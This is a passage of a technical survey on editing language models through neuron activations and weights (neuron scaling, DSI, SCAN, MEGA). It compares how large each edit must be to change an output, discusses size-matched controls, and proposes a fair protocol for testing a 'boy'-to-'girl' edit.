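Scaling has one free parameter, the factor $\alpha$. The smallest factor that works here is 1.95, which gives a norm of 1.24. This is slightly above the minimum of 1.2 because scaling can move the activations only along the line through zero and their current values. A single neuron has only one line to move along, so a search over $\alpha$ finds the true minimum unless the neuron is silent. The factor also has an advantage over the norm, because rescaling a gated neuron's weights doesn't change it.

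An offset is guaranteed to reach $N(S)$ only if it has a free value for every neuron and the optimizer minimizes the norm subject to the edit succeeding. Most published methods optimize a different objective.

Ernst and colleagues distinguish replacing an activation from adding to it. Zeroing or patching a neuron gives it the same value whatever the input, so the size of the change varies from prompt to prompt. Adding a fixed offset makes the same size change each time, and the neuron still responds to its input. If the edit continues while the model writes, its norm builds up over tokens, so a change of length $r$ at each of 64 tokens has a total norm of $8r$.

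### Silencing gendered neurons

The study closest to the edit on Tom sets neuron activations to zero. You et al. ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on sentences with feminine, masculine or gender-neutral wording and looked for feed-forward neurons that favour one category. Their score combines the standardized difference in mean activation, the difference in the log-odds of a positive activation, and the relative difference between the means. They then asked the model to rewrite a sentence in a target gender while zeroing the neurons of the other two categories.

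The effects on wording were small. For feminine rewrites on the larger of two datasets, the share of feminine words rose by 0.17 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 and by 0.89 in Llama 3.1. With 20-word sentences, that is one more feminine word about every 30 sentences in Qwen and every 6 in Llama. There was little room for improvement because the prompt already specifies the target gender. An older method, which picks the most active neurons for each gender and drops those that overlap, lowered the share of feminine words by 3.8 points in Qwen 2.5 and 4.4 in Llama 3.1, even though the target was feminine.

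Two human annotators saw a larger benefit from silencing the neurons. They found the target gender in 85.4% and 86.9% of ordinary rewrites, and in 99.0% and 94.4% of those with silenced neurons. They disagreed about the effect on meaning. One thought the edited model preserved it slightly more often, and the other thought it did so less often (85.9% against 93.4% for ordinary rewrites). The results also varied with the thresholds used to select neurons. In a test of other settings on the smaller dataset, the change in feminine words ranged from −0.22 to +0.08 points, compared with +0.07 for the chosen settings. Because the effect changes sign with the threshold, it is weak evidence for any particular set of neurons.

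Silencing also has a limit that better selection can't remove: it can take away support for "boy", but it can't activate a neuron that favours female words and is silent on Tom's prompt. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same limit for grammatical number, where the margin is the logit of the right verb form, such as "are", minus that of the wrong one, "is". The experiment replaced activations with their averages over a dataset, a gentler alternative to zeroing. In Llama 3.1 8B, doing this to about 200 feed-forward neurons lowered the margin roughly as much as doing it to all of them. But the averages don't depend on whether this subject is singular or plural, so using them removes support for "are" without adding support for "is".

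### Scaling a single neuron

In another experiment, Arora and colleagues changed a model's answer through one neuron. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. An attribution method picked out 257 neurons for this question, and they sorted 23 of those with clear descriptions into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, produced capitals of other states.

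They then scaled only the neuron with the highest attribution score in the "say a capital" group (neuron 8079 in layer 23) on 50 such questions, using factors from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25. In most cases, they could flip the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

Every factor is within 1 of the original, so each successful change is no larger than the neuron's own activation at the edited positions. A finer search would give the exact size of the smallest successful change for that neuron on each question. The published results are factors and probabilities, so they don't show how the size of the change compares with that needed for other neurons.

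The change needed may also have been small partly because of which answers were chosen. "Texas" is an intermediate step in the same question, so it may have ranked close behind "Austin" before the edit. Changing "Austin" to "Boston" would be a harder test, because a neuron that promotes capitals in general has no obvious way to promote a particular one.

### Distributed Sparse Interventions

An edit that has to work on many prompts often needs to raise some units and lower others, each by its own amount. Ernst and colleagues search for such a set of offsets with a method called Distributed Sparse Interventions (DSI). The units DSI changes are coordinates of attention-head outputs at the last token position, not feed-forward neurons. The three models have between 69,632 and 147,456 such units, so even a set of 64 is less than 0.1% of the total.

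The aim is to switch on a task. Given only the word "Ecuador", a model can't know that the user wants its capital. With ten worked examples in front of it, the task is clear. DSI tries to produce the same behaviour without the examples, in steps:

1. Average each unit's activation over 100 prompts with ten examples and over 100 bare prompts. The difference, $a'_i$, sets the scale of the change to that unit.
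2. On the bare prompts, compute a stabilized gradient $\tilde g_i$ of the right answer's logit. The predicted effect of changing the unit by $a'_i$ is $\tilde g_i\, a'_i$.
3. Select the $n$ units with the largest predicted effects and give each a multiplier $s_i = 1$.
4. Refine the edit $\delta_i = s_i\, a'_i$ to make the right answers more probable. After each step, keep at most $n$ non-zero multipliers, so units can leave the set and others can enter. The search runs for up to 50 steps from each of ten starting points.

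The stabilized gradient replaces the slope of a curved function with the ratio of its output to its input, holds the divisor in the rescaling layers constant, and halves the gradient through products. This can make predictions about silencing a neuron more accurate but predictions about increasing its activation less accurate. For example, the neuron discussed earlier lowers the margin by $4\tanh(a/2)$ and has an activation of 4, so the ordinary slope is 0.14 and the ratio is 0.96. Multiplying the ratio by the activation gives 3.86, exactly how much silencing the neuron would raise the margin. But raising the activation from 4 to 5 lowers the margin by only 0.09, which is much closer to the ordinary slope than to the ratio.

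Refinement is necessary because changes to different units interact. Ernst and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that computes $x^2$ by copying its input and multiplying the two copies. At $x = 1$, adding 1 to the input raises the output by 3, and adding 1 to one of the copies raises it by 1. Making both changes raises it by 5, but gradients computed at the start predict a total of 3. Recomputing the gradients after the first change recovers part of the difference.

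They tested DSI on six tasks that require producing a new word, such as translating into French, and six that require picking a word from the prompt, such as the only fruit in a list of three. The models were Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The table gives average accuracy on bare prompts, with tasks that require a new word before the slash and tasks that require picking one from the prompt after it. Function vectors are dense vectors built from the average outputs of important attention heads and added to the residual stream, here at the best layer for each task.

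| Method | Llama 3.2 | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.02 / 0.28 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.12 |
| Function vector | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.33 / 0.43 | – |
| 64 units, one shared strength | 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.53 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.74 |
| 64 units, full DSI | 0.89 / 0.98 | 0.87 / 0.98 | 0.86 / 0.96 |

Using as many units as the residual stream has dimensions (2,560 to 4,096) added at most three points to the DSI results. With 64 units or fewer, the edited models often matched the accuracy of ten-example prompts. Sets of fewer than 64 units worked clearly better when spread over several layers, while a single layer could be enough for sets of 64 or more.

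The comparison with function vectors gives DSI an advantage, because DSI's optimizer adjusts the edit directly to produce the right answers, while a function vector is an average. AxBench, a benchmark for steering a model's writing towards a concept, offers a stricter comparison because some of the dense methods are also optimized. On AxBench, DSI performed about as well as recent dense methods when it used as many units as the residual stream has dimensions. On the larger of two models, 81 units appeared in more than 80% of the 256-unit edits that Ernst and colleagues examined, for concepts as different as grammatical patterns and subject matter. Those units probably help to express many kinds of concepts.

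Comparing full DSI with the row for one shared strength shows how much the refinement contributes. The shared-strength method takes the units with the largest predicted effects and searches for a single multiplier for all of them, which amounts to a search along a fixed direction. With the same number of units, full DSI was 14 to 34 percentage points more accurate. The evidence for the stabilized gradient is weaker. In the versions with 64 units and no refinement, using it instead of the ordinary gradient clearly raised two of the six averages and slightly lowered three others.

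A linear estimate of the size of an edit can fail when neurons behave like the units in the English-to-French task that lowered the right answer's logit, contrary to the gradient's prediction. Suppose that each unit added to the first neuron in the running example raises the margin by 0.5 instead of lowering it by 1.5. The linear solution, (0.72, 0.96), then leaves a margin of 1.44, and scaling it up until the words tie gives a norm of 2.31. The smallest edit that produces a tie lowers the first neuron by 0.35 and raises the second by 1.41, for a norm of 1.46. The linear formula's estimate of 1.2 is therefore too low, and the 2.31 found by searching along its direction is much too high.

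DSI doesn't return a minimum norm, because its loss keeps falling as the right answer's probability rises, even after that answer ranks first. Ernst and colleagues checked that the refined edits don't work better simply because they are stronger. The absolute strength summed over units was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than that of the unrefined edits. But that sum is an L1 measure, and two edits with the same sum can have very different L2 norms. To get an upper bound on $N(S)$ for one prompt, one could keep the units DSI selects, shrink the offsets until the right answer barely ranks first, and then minimize the norm over those units.

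### SCAN: editing facts through sparse features

Activation edits can also serve as a substitute for weight editing, if something decides when to apply them. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, build such a system on transcoders, auxiliary networks that learn to reproduce the output of a feed-forward block as a sum of sparse features. For each fact, SCAN traces which features contribute to the old answer, directly or through others, and keeps those that are active at the last token of the subject. It then optimizes new output vectors $\hat f_u$ for these features until the new answer becomes likely, and adds the difference to the model's residual stream:

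$$\Delta h = \sum_u z_u\,(\hat f_u - f_u)$$

where $z_u$ is the activation of feature $u$ and $f_u$ its original output vector. The model's own weights never change. For a new prompt, SCAN traces the active features again and compares them with those stored for each edit. If they overlap enough, it adds the corresponding change.

The table shows results after 1,000 sequential edits on CounterFact, a standard collection of counterfactual statements. Each cell gives the percentages of successful edits, successful paraphrases and preserved unrelated answers. GRACE is an older method that also stores its edits outside the weights.

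| Method | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.6 | 9.3 / 5.4 / 0.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.7 / 39.6 / 45.9 | 91.9 / 25.9 / 74.5 |
| GRACE | 100 / 1.0 / 99.8 | 100 / 0.7 / 100 |
| SCAN | 100 / 86.7 / 95.1 | 100 / 98.3 / 93.0 |

MEMIT wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch, but here it collapses after ten batches of 100. On general benchmarks, the accuracy of the model edited with MEMIT falls towards zero after 2,000 edits, while SCAN preserves the model's abilities after 3,000.

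Much of this advantage comes from the lookup. Weight edits accumulate in the same matrices and affect every prompt, whereas SCAN applies an edit only when the prompt seems to match. GRACE preserves other answers just as well without using sparse features. The features do help SCAN recognize paraphrases, which GRACE almost always fails to do. In Qwen3, features at the last subject token overlapped by 0.59 on average between a prompt and its paraphrase, and by 0.16 between a prompt and an unrelated one (identical sets would score 1). With features from all positions, the overlaps were 0.26 and 0.30, so they could not distinguish paraphrases from unrelated prompts. Many of those features represent general concepts, such as languages, and respond to any question about a person's native tongue.

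SCAN's loss rewards the new answer but doesn't penalize $\|\Delta h\|$, so the results don't show how small the injected vector could be. The earlier formula for weight edits would apply with little change, using $z_u$ in place of a neuron's activation.

### MEGA: using one edit to guide another

Given the doubts about causal tracing, it may help to examine models after an edit instead of before it. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) edited facts with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and instructions in the prompt, then measured how each layer's contribution to the old and new answers had changed. With all four methods, attention in the middle and late layers accounted for most of the added support for the new answer. Attention and feed-forward blocks both helped suppress the old one. ROME changes a single feed-forward matrix, so its effect must spread well beyond the layer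 it edits.

The paper's method, MEGA, steers the layers identified by this analysis. It collects last-token activations for prompts that represent the old fact and the new one, compresses them to 512 dimensions, and fits a map $h \mapsto Ah + b$ that takes the first set to the second. When a prompt is close enough to the edited fact, MEGA applies this map to the residual stream just after attention, in layers 15 to 40 of GPT2-XL or 13 to 31 of LLaMA2-7B, changing far more than a handful of neurons.

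The map comes from optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with the smallest average squared movement. MEGA therefore minimizes a kind of L2 distance, but for a more demanding goal. Moving all of Tom's activations to where Anna's would be can take a much larger change than making "girl" score higher than "boy".

Cao and colleagues tested 120 CounterFact edits, one at a time. In two of the tests, the prompt challenges the new fact and asks the model to reconsider. SAKE is an older method that fits a similar map but applies it only in the last layer. These are the results for LLaMA2-7B, as proportions.

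| Method | Success | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts preserved | First challenge | Second challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| MEMIT | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| SAKE | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| MEGA | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

MEGA's large lead over the weight editors appears when the model is challenged with an objection, and SAKE's lead there is nearly as large. Both act at the last token, after the model has processed the objection, which probably explains most of the difference. On a second dataset, Popular, which tests aliases and facts that follow from the edit, MEGA succeeded in 82% of edits to LLaMA2-7B, against 99% for ROME, and its average over all tests was also lower (0.42 against 0.50). On GPT2-XL, MEGA's success rate was again lower than ROME's, but its average was higher (0.50 against 0.40).

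The evidence for choosing layers by attribution is mixed. When Cao and colleagues steered only the attention outputs of GPT2-XL, layers 15 to 40 averaged 0.90 on CounterFact and layers 31 to 47 only 0.59. But with the full method, both ranges averaged 0.96, so the choice hardly mattered as long as it included late layers. Steering only the feed-forward outputs in layers 15 to 40 succeeded in about 3% of cases, although ROME succeeds by editing a feed-forward block in that range. Token position may explain the difference, since ROME's change acts at the last token of the subject, where later attention can still carry it forward.

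## How the methods compare when the size of the edit is counted

No published study appears to have reported the L2 norm of the change needed to turn "boy" into "girl" with each of three sets of neurons, chosen by activation, by contribution and by causal tracing. The closest experiments measure other things. Yu and Ananiadou show which words their gender neurons favour, which gives the direction of an edit but not its size. In *NEAT* (2025), switching off 11 neurons linked to male stereotypes lowered a stereotype score from 61.3% to 50.3%, and switching off 11 linked to female stereotypes brought it to 50.1%, where 50% means no preference. These results give the number of neurons switched off but not the size of the change.

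Yavuz reports the share of the original margin that an intervention removes, so a share above 1 means the answer has flipped. His four interventions set the neurons to zero, to their average, to their values on another prompt, or to their values on a chosen source prompt. The share shows clearly whether an edit succeeded, but two edits that both remove the whole margin can differ greatly in length.

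### Four neurons and three rankings

A constructed example shows what a direct comparison might find. Suppose that the margin is 3, that $\|d\|$ is 2, and that four invented neurons in one block have these values on Tom's prompt:

| Neuron | Activation | Sensitivity | Absolute contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 3.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| D | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

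If an edit may change only two neurons, the linear formulas for the direct path give these minimum norms:

| Neurons ranked by | Pair | Norm of activation edit | Norm of weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | A, B | 5.88 | 0.30 |
| Sensitivity | C, D | 1.20 | 1.47 |
| Absolute contribution | B, D | 1.46 | 0.47 |
| Average of all six possible pairs | – | 2.32 | 0.58 |

For an activation edit, the two most sensitive neurons are the best pair to choose and the two most active are the worst. The order is reversed for a weight edit, so a researcher who chose the pair by sensitivity and then edited weights would do worse than with any other pair.

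The reversal doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Under the linear formulas, the best set of a given size always contains the neurons with the largest sensitivities for an activation edit, and those with the largest activations for a weight edit. The linear approximation therefore gives the best ranking without an experiment. An experiment could still measure how much worse the other rankings do, and test whether the approximation holds for edits large enough to change the word.

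The contribution score multiplies the two quantities, so it tends to pick neurons that do reasonably well on both, but it doesn't always find the best compromise. Editing A and D would take a norm of 1.50 for activations, slightly larger than for B and D, and 0.36 for weights, which is smaller than for B and D. None of the three rankings selects A and D.

The ranking also depends on the sign. A researcher looking for the neurons that most support "boy" would rank B first and D last, since D supports "girl". The top two would be B and C, with norms of 1.90 and 0.50.

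The table leaves out causal tracing because the neurons it selects depend on a second prompt. Suppose that on Anna's prompt B is lower by 1.0, C is higher by 1.0, and A and D are unchanged. Restoring one neuron at a time then lowers the margin by 0.5 for B and 1.5 for C, so tracing selects B and C, and the activation edit has size 1.90. If D is also higher by 1.0, its effect is 2.0, so tracing selects C and D, and the size is 1.20. Tracing with a different pair of names can therefore give a different edit size, even though the model and Tom's prompt are the same.

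### Edit distance, success and coherence

Bhalla and colleagues came closest to publishing a comparison of methods by the size of the edit, in 2024. They tried to make four older models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, mention a given topic such as coffee, chess or yoga while continuing an open-ended prompt. They divided the length of each change to the residual stream by the length of the original vector, and plotted success against this ratio.

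Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the change. The logit lens multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token. They edited with it by raising the score of the topic's token and converting the scores back into a vector. The tuned lens does the same after a learned linear transformation. Other edits used sparse features, the weights of linear probes, or steering vectors, which are average differences between activations on contrasting sentences. On Gemma2-2b only, they also tested ReFT-r1, a set of directions learned from labelled concepts.

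At any given distance, the two lens methods generally succeeded most often, except in comparison with ReFT-r1. Sparse features, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits. Bhalla and colleagues also published example outputs for the topic "yoga", with the edit distance and a coherence score for each. These are the examples from Gemma2-2b:

| Method | Distance at a good strength | Coherence | Distance at the highest strength tested | Coherence |
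|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.3 | 8 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Logit lens | 0.6 | 7 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Steering vector | 0.6 | 5 | 1.3 | 5 |
| Probe | 0.7 | 5 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Sparse feature | 0.9 | 6 | 1.2 | 5 |

Each row compares two selected outputs, written for different prompts, so the table isn't enough to rank the methods. Even the edits that worked well changed the vector by 30% to 90% of its length, which is hard to call small. With the logit lens, the text went from sensible to endlessly repeating "Yoga" as the distance rose from 0.6 to 0.7.

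A language model scored coherence, and its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on which model wrote the text. Across all topics, the logit lens and tuned lens reached success rates of about 0.5 and 0.6 while keeping coherence within one point of its normal average. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than any internal edit.

The test probably favours the lens methods, because an edit counted as successful if the topic's name appeared in the text, and the lens methods raise the score of that word. Sparse features are also at a disadvantage because the edit replaces the original vector with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, so the distance is above zero even if the feature doesn't change. Adding only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions to the original vector would remove this extra distance. Bhalla and colleagues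 mainly blame inaccurate labels, such as a feature labelled "references to coffee" that sometimes responds to beans.

They also found that edits with sparse features pointed almost at right angles to edits with the lens methods, even when both succeeded. If success depended on one linear margin, the shortest edit would lie along its gradient, and an edit at an angle $\theta$ to that gradient would have to be $1/\cos\theta$ times as long. Two edits at right angles can't both be closer than 45° to the gradient, so at least one of them would have to be at least 1.41 times as long as the shortest edit.

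In one of their harder tests, which resembles the edit on Tom, Bhalla and colleagues tried to make models write text with more female wording. The logit lens version raised the scores of ten tokens, including "she" and "herself". No internal method worked consistently across this and two other complex concepts. For these concepts, they compared success with coherence but not with edit distance, so the gender test doesn't show how large an edit was needed.

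### Hidden-state changes after a weight edit

In 2026, Ren and colleagues measured how far a single weight edit moves a model's internal states on ordinary text. They ran 100,000 passages from the web through the original and the edited model, recorded the output of the feed-forward block at several layers, and averaged the length of the difference. Besides ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, they tested MEND, in which a second trained network predicts the weight change, and WISE, which stores edits in additional parameters. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

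| Method | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 30 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.28 | 1.79 | 2.71 | 9.00 | 0.53 |
| MEMIT | 1.24 | 1.79 | 2.71 | 9.00 | 0.03 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.24 | 1.79 | 2.71 | 9.00 | 0.05 |
| MEND | – | – | – | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| WISE | – | – | – | 0.07 | 0.20 |

The first three methods compute different updates, yet their averages are identical to two decimal places at layers 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The change also reaches 9.00 at layer 30 and almost vanishes at layer 31, which is odd because a disturbance in one layer normally carries forward into the next. A similar pattern appears in another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where MEND's average is 0.46 at layer 29, 7.19 at layer 30 and 0.70 at layer 31, and ROME's average at layer 30 is 7.20. Most of the change in these layers therefore probably comes from something the measurements share, such as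 a difference in how the researchers recorded the two sets of states. Ren and colleagues use the figures to argue that single edits cause small changes in most layers, not to rank the methods, and the figures for the middle layers can't support a ranking.

The methods do differ at the last layer, where ROME's average change was larger than MEMIT's and AlphaEdit's in all three decoder-only models that Ren and colleagues tested. ROME's average was 0.53 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.42 in the DeepSeek model and 0.32 in Llama-2-13B. MEMIT had the smallest change of the three in the first two models (0.03 in both), and AlphaEdit had the smallest in Llama-2-13B (0.07).

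Even in one layer of one model, the order depends on how one summarizes the changes. At layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average and the largest change give opposite rankings:

| Method | Average change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| WISE | 0.20 | 70.90 |
| ROME | 0.53 | 13.76 |
| MEND | 0.75 | 5.89 |

WISE hardly affects most passages but changes a few enormously, while MEND changes many passages slightly. An average would hide rare but severe damage.

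Raw lengths are also hard to compare between layers. In T5-3B, an older encoder-decoder model, a single MEND edit caused average changes from 0.16 to 3,760, depending on where Ren and colleagues measured them. They therefore also divided the change along each direction by the usual size of the activations in that direction, much as the variance-scaled norm does for neurons. As they edited a model repeatedly, larger values of this measure went with fewer successful edits for MEMIT (a rank correlation of −0.96), ROME (−0.86) and WISE (−0.77), but not clearly for AlphaEdit (−0.20). These correlations alone don't show that larger changes cause edits to fail, because both the changes and the failures can build up as the number of edits grows.

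### Why weight changes and hidden-state changes need separate rankings

A weight edit and the hidden-state change it causes have different units, and the same weight edit can have a large effect on some prompts and none on others. The four-neuron example shows how the rankings can come apart. The smallest weight edits to the three pairs all change the block's output on Tom's prompt by exactly the same vector, of length $m/\|d\| = 1.5$. Now take an unrelated prompt on which A and B are as active as before but C and D are silent:

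| Pair | Norm of weight edit | Output change on Tom's prompt | Output change on the unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.30 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B, D | 0.47 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| C, D | 1.47 | 1.5 | 0 |

A and B are the smallest edit by weight norm. All three pairs tie on the change on Tom's prompt, and C and D cause the least change on the unrelated prompt. Bhalla and colleagues measured distances on the prompt being edited, which corresponds to the change on Tom's prompt. Ren and colleagues measured mostly on unrelated text, which corresponds to the change on the unrelated prompt. Ranking the two sets of figures together would mix the size of an edit with its side effects.

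After many edits, the norms of the weights and the activations can even move in opposite directions. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges* (2025) reports that the norm of an edited weight matrix grows with successive updates, whether they come from fine-tuning, a trained editor network or methods like ROME, while the norm of the model's internal activations falls. These norms measure the whole matrix and the whole activation vector, not the changes to them, but they show that someone who monitors only the activations could misjudge what is happening to the weights.

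Activation edits and weight edits can be compared by how far each changes the block's output on the target prompt. In this example, an activation edit on the direct path must also change that output by at least 1.5. The smallest weight edit always achieves this minimum because it can push straight along $d$, so it would never need a larger change than an activation edit. But an activation edit can be switched off for other prompts, an advantage this scale doesn't measure.

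### Controls of the same size

A large enough edit can change a model's output regardless of what the edit represents. Comparing it with a meaningless edit of the same size tests whether the content matters. Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Once Upon a Bias*, using the words "son" and "daughter". They asked 16 language models for bedtime stories and found that stories for sons contained more words about agency, while stories for daughters contained more about communion (warmth and concern for others). They then tried to transfer this difference inside Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

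The experiment ran the prompt twice for each of 96 combinations of country and narrator, once for a son and once for a daughter. At the last token of the prompt, it replaced the output of one transformer block with the output from the other run, separately at blocks 7, 14 and 21 of 28. The control instead moved the original vector by the same distance in a random direction.

Without any intervention, stories for sons had 4.83 more agency words per 1,000 than stories for daughters, and 8.99 fewer communion words. Three blocks, two kinds of words and two directions of transfer gave 12 comparisons between the swap and the random change. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the smallest corrected p-value was 0.744. In the comparison with the smallest p-value, putting the state for a son into the prompt for a daughter at block 7 led to 1.4 more communion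 words per 1,000 than the random change did, although stories for sons normally have fewer.

Yet a classifier predicted from the states at these blocks whether the story was for a son or a daughter, with at least 99.7% accuracy. Swapping the state at one token position had no reliable effect on the story. One likely reason is that the prompt still contained the original "son" or "daughter", so the model could use that word while writing. The swap also replaced a whole vector, so the experiment doesn't test edits to a few neurons.

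Muthukumarana and colleagues warn that a non-significant result doesn't prove that the swap and the random change are equivalent. Their confidence intervals do rule out a large transfer at these sites, however. In the expected direction, the intervals for communion extend to at most 1.8 of the 9.0-word gap, and those for agency to at most 2.5 of the 4.8-word gap. (Each is a separate 95% interval, without correction for the number of tests.)

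A random direction is a lenient control. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/55 of its length along any particular direction, so it will hardly move the margin between two words. Almost any difference between two real prompts might move the margin more. A stricter control would use a real difference unrelated to gender, such as the change in activations when the story is set in another country, scaled to the same length.

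Research on electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of brain activity shows more clearly how much an unmatched control can mislead. In *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) removed the 8–12 Hz band, known as alpha waves, from the input to EEG models and measured how much this changed how often sparse features were active. As a control, they removed an equally wide band at 30–34 Hz. Over 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer, removing alpha waves had on average 7.33 times the effect of the control, and the effect was larger in every combination. The two bands were matched in width but not in how much removing them changed the input, so this difference alone does not show that the features represent alpha waves.

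But low frequencies are stronger in these recordings, so removing the alpha band also changed the signal 3.4 to 8.3 times as much, depending on the dataset. Cao, Li and Zhu therefore weakened the larger of the two edits in each recording until both changed the signal equally. The average ratio fell to 1.42, and the ratio was above one in only 19 of the 27 combinations. Some preference for alpha waves remained, but most of the original contrast disappeared.

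Another method was to leave the edits unchanged and divide the responses by the size of the edits afterwards. The ratio of the response to alpha waves to the response to the control was 1.32 when size was measured as the distance between the original and edited signals, and 0.28 when it was measured as the energy removed. The features therefore seemed to respond more to alpha waves than to the control by the first measure, but less by the second.

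Dividing an edit's effect by its size gives a fair comparison only if the effect is proportional to the size. On the levelling-off curve used earlier, $4\tanh(\delta/2)$, the effect per unit is 1.85 for a change of 1 but only 1.52 for a change of 2. Matching the edits in size before measuring their effects avoids this problem.

Cao, Li and Zhu did not test language models, so their figures don't show how strong the effect would be there. But the same confound can easily arise in them. For example, silencing the most active neurons in a layer is always at least as large an edit as silencing the same number of random ones. A larger change in the output is therefore not enough to show that the most active neurons are better suited to the task.

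### A protocol for "boy" and "girl"

A fair comparison would use one model and several hundred prompts that it completes with "boy", with varied names and contexts. It should also test the opposite edit on prompts that the model completes with "girl", to check whether some neurons simply make one word more likely regardless of the prompt. Researchers would rank the neurons on half of the prompts and measure the size of the change each edit takes on the other half. Otherwise a ranking could look good because it fits quirks of the prompts used to make it.

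A fair comparison requires every method to choose from the same neurons at the same token position. Traces for facts often peak at the last token of the subject, while activation and contribution scores usually come from the last token of the prompt, so comparing the methods as published would partly compare token positions. The top neurons by sensitivity are a useful reference for activation edits, and the top neurons by activation are a useful reference for weight edits, because these are the best choices if the model is linear.

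The two kinds of edit need separate results. Within each kind, every set should get the same solver, the same number of random starting points and the same threshold for success. A margin of −0.1 would be reasonable, since it is clearly past a tie but doesn't require a much larger edit. The results should include both the plain and the variance-scaled norm, because the scale of gated neurons is arbitrary.

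Comparing each method with at least a hundred random sets of neurons of each size, drawn from the same layers, would show how much of its advantage comes from the choice of neurons. For weight edits, a second group of random sets should also match the chosen neurons in activation. This would test whether a set does well because its neurons are related to gender or just because they are active.

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) argue for judging an edit by both the number of features it changes and its geometric size. They point out that editing is trivial if one may change many features or replace the whole activation vector with the desired one. They use this complete replacement as a standard for how far an edit ought to change the model's behaviour. For Tom, it would mean copying in all of Anna's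 activations at the chosen site. The length of that change would also be a useful reference for size, because an edit to a few neurons is not small if it has to be longer than the complete replacement.

Reporting both quantities means publishing a curve and not a single number. The four invented neurons show why. These are the norms of the smallest activation edit as the permitted number of neurons grows:

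| Number of neurons | Ranked by activation | Ranked by absolute contribution | Ranked by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 5.88 | 1.46 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Editing a single neuron chosen by activation takes a change 20 times as large as editing one chosen by sensitivity. With three neurons, the change is only 24% larger, and with four the choice of ranking doesn't matter because every ranking selects the same set. A study that tested only sets of three would therefore miss the large difference between the methods for single neurons.

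A second curve should show the share of prompts on which the word changes as the permitted norm increases. Averaging the minimum norm can mislead because it is infinite on any prompt where no edit to the set works. Suppose editing one set changes the word on 60% of prompts at a norm of 1 and never on the rest, while editing another changes it on every prompt at a norm of 2. Averaging only the successful edits would make the first set look twice as good. The curves would show that the first set is better when the limit is at least 1 but below 2, and the second when it is 2 or more.

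## Whether the concept changed or only the word

The margin compares two words after one prompt. If an edit has changed Tom's gender inside the model, and not only the next word, then other outputs should change with it and some should stay as they were. Most of these consequences match tests that researchers already use for edited facts:

| If Tom is now a girl, the model should | Example prompt | Expected continuation | Standard test |
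|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the new word | Tom was a cheerful little | girl | Reliability, or efficacy |
| Choose it after other wordings | Everyone in the village knew Tom as a lively little | girl | Generality, or generalization |
| Use matching pronouns | Tom went home and took off | her shoes | Portability |
| Use matching kinship words | Tom's mother was proud of her only | daughter | Portability |
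| Answer questions consistently | Is Tom a boy or a girl? | a girl | Portability |
| Leave other boys alone | Tom's friend Jack was a cheerful little | boy | Locality |
| Write readable text | Any of these | No endless repetition | Fluency |

Portability is whether an edit carries over to the facts that follow from it. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, give the example of an edit that changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard. When asked which city he studied in, the model should now answer Boston instead of Dublin. They cite earlier work in which editing methods scored about 90% on generality but only 50% on portability.

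The usual fluency score is a weak test of whether text makes sense. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the entropy of the two-word and three-word sequences in the generated text. A story about "a cheerful little girl, and his mother" contradicts itself but would score well because it isn't repetitive.

The pronoun test can also mislead. Once an edited model has written "girl", its later layers can use that word as context, so "her" may follow even if the model's representation of Tom hasn't changed. In a fair test, the pronoun comes before any other gendered word.

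### An edit that passes only the first test

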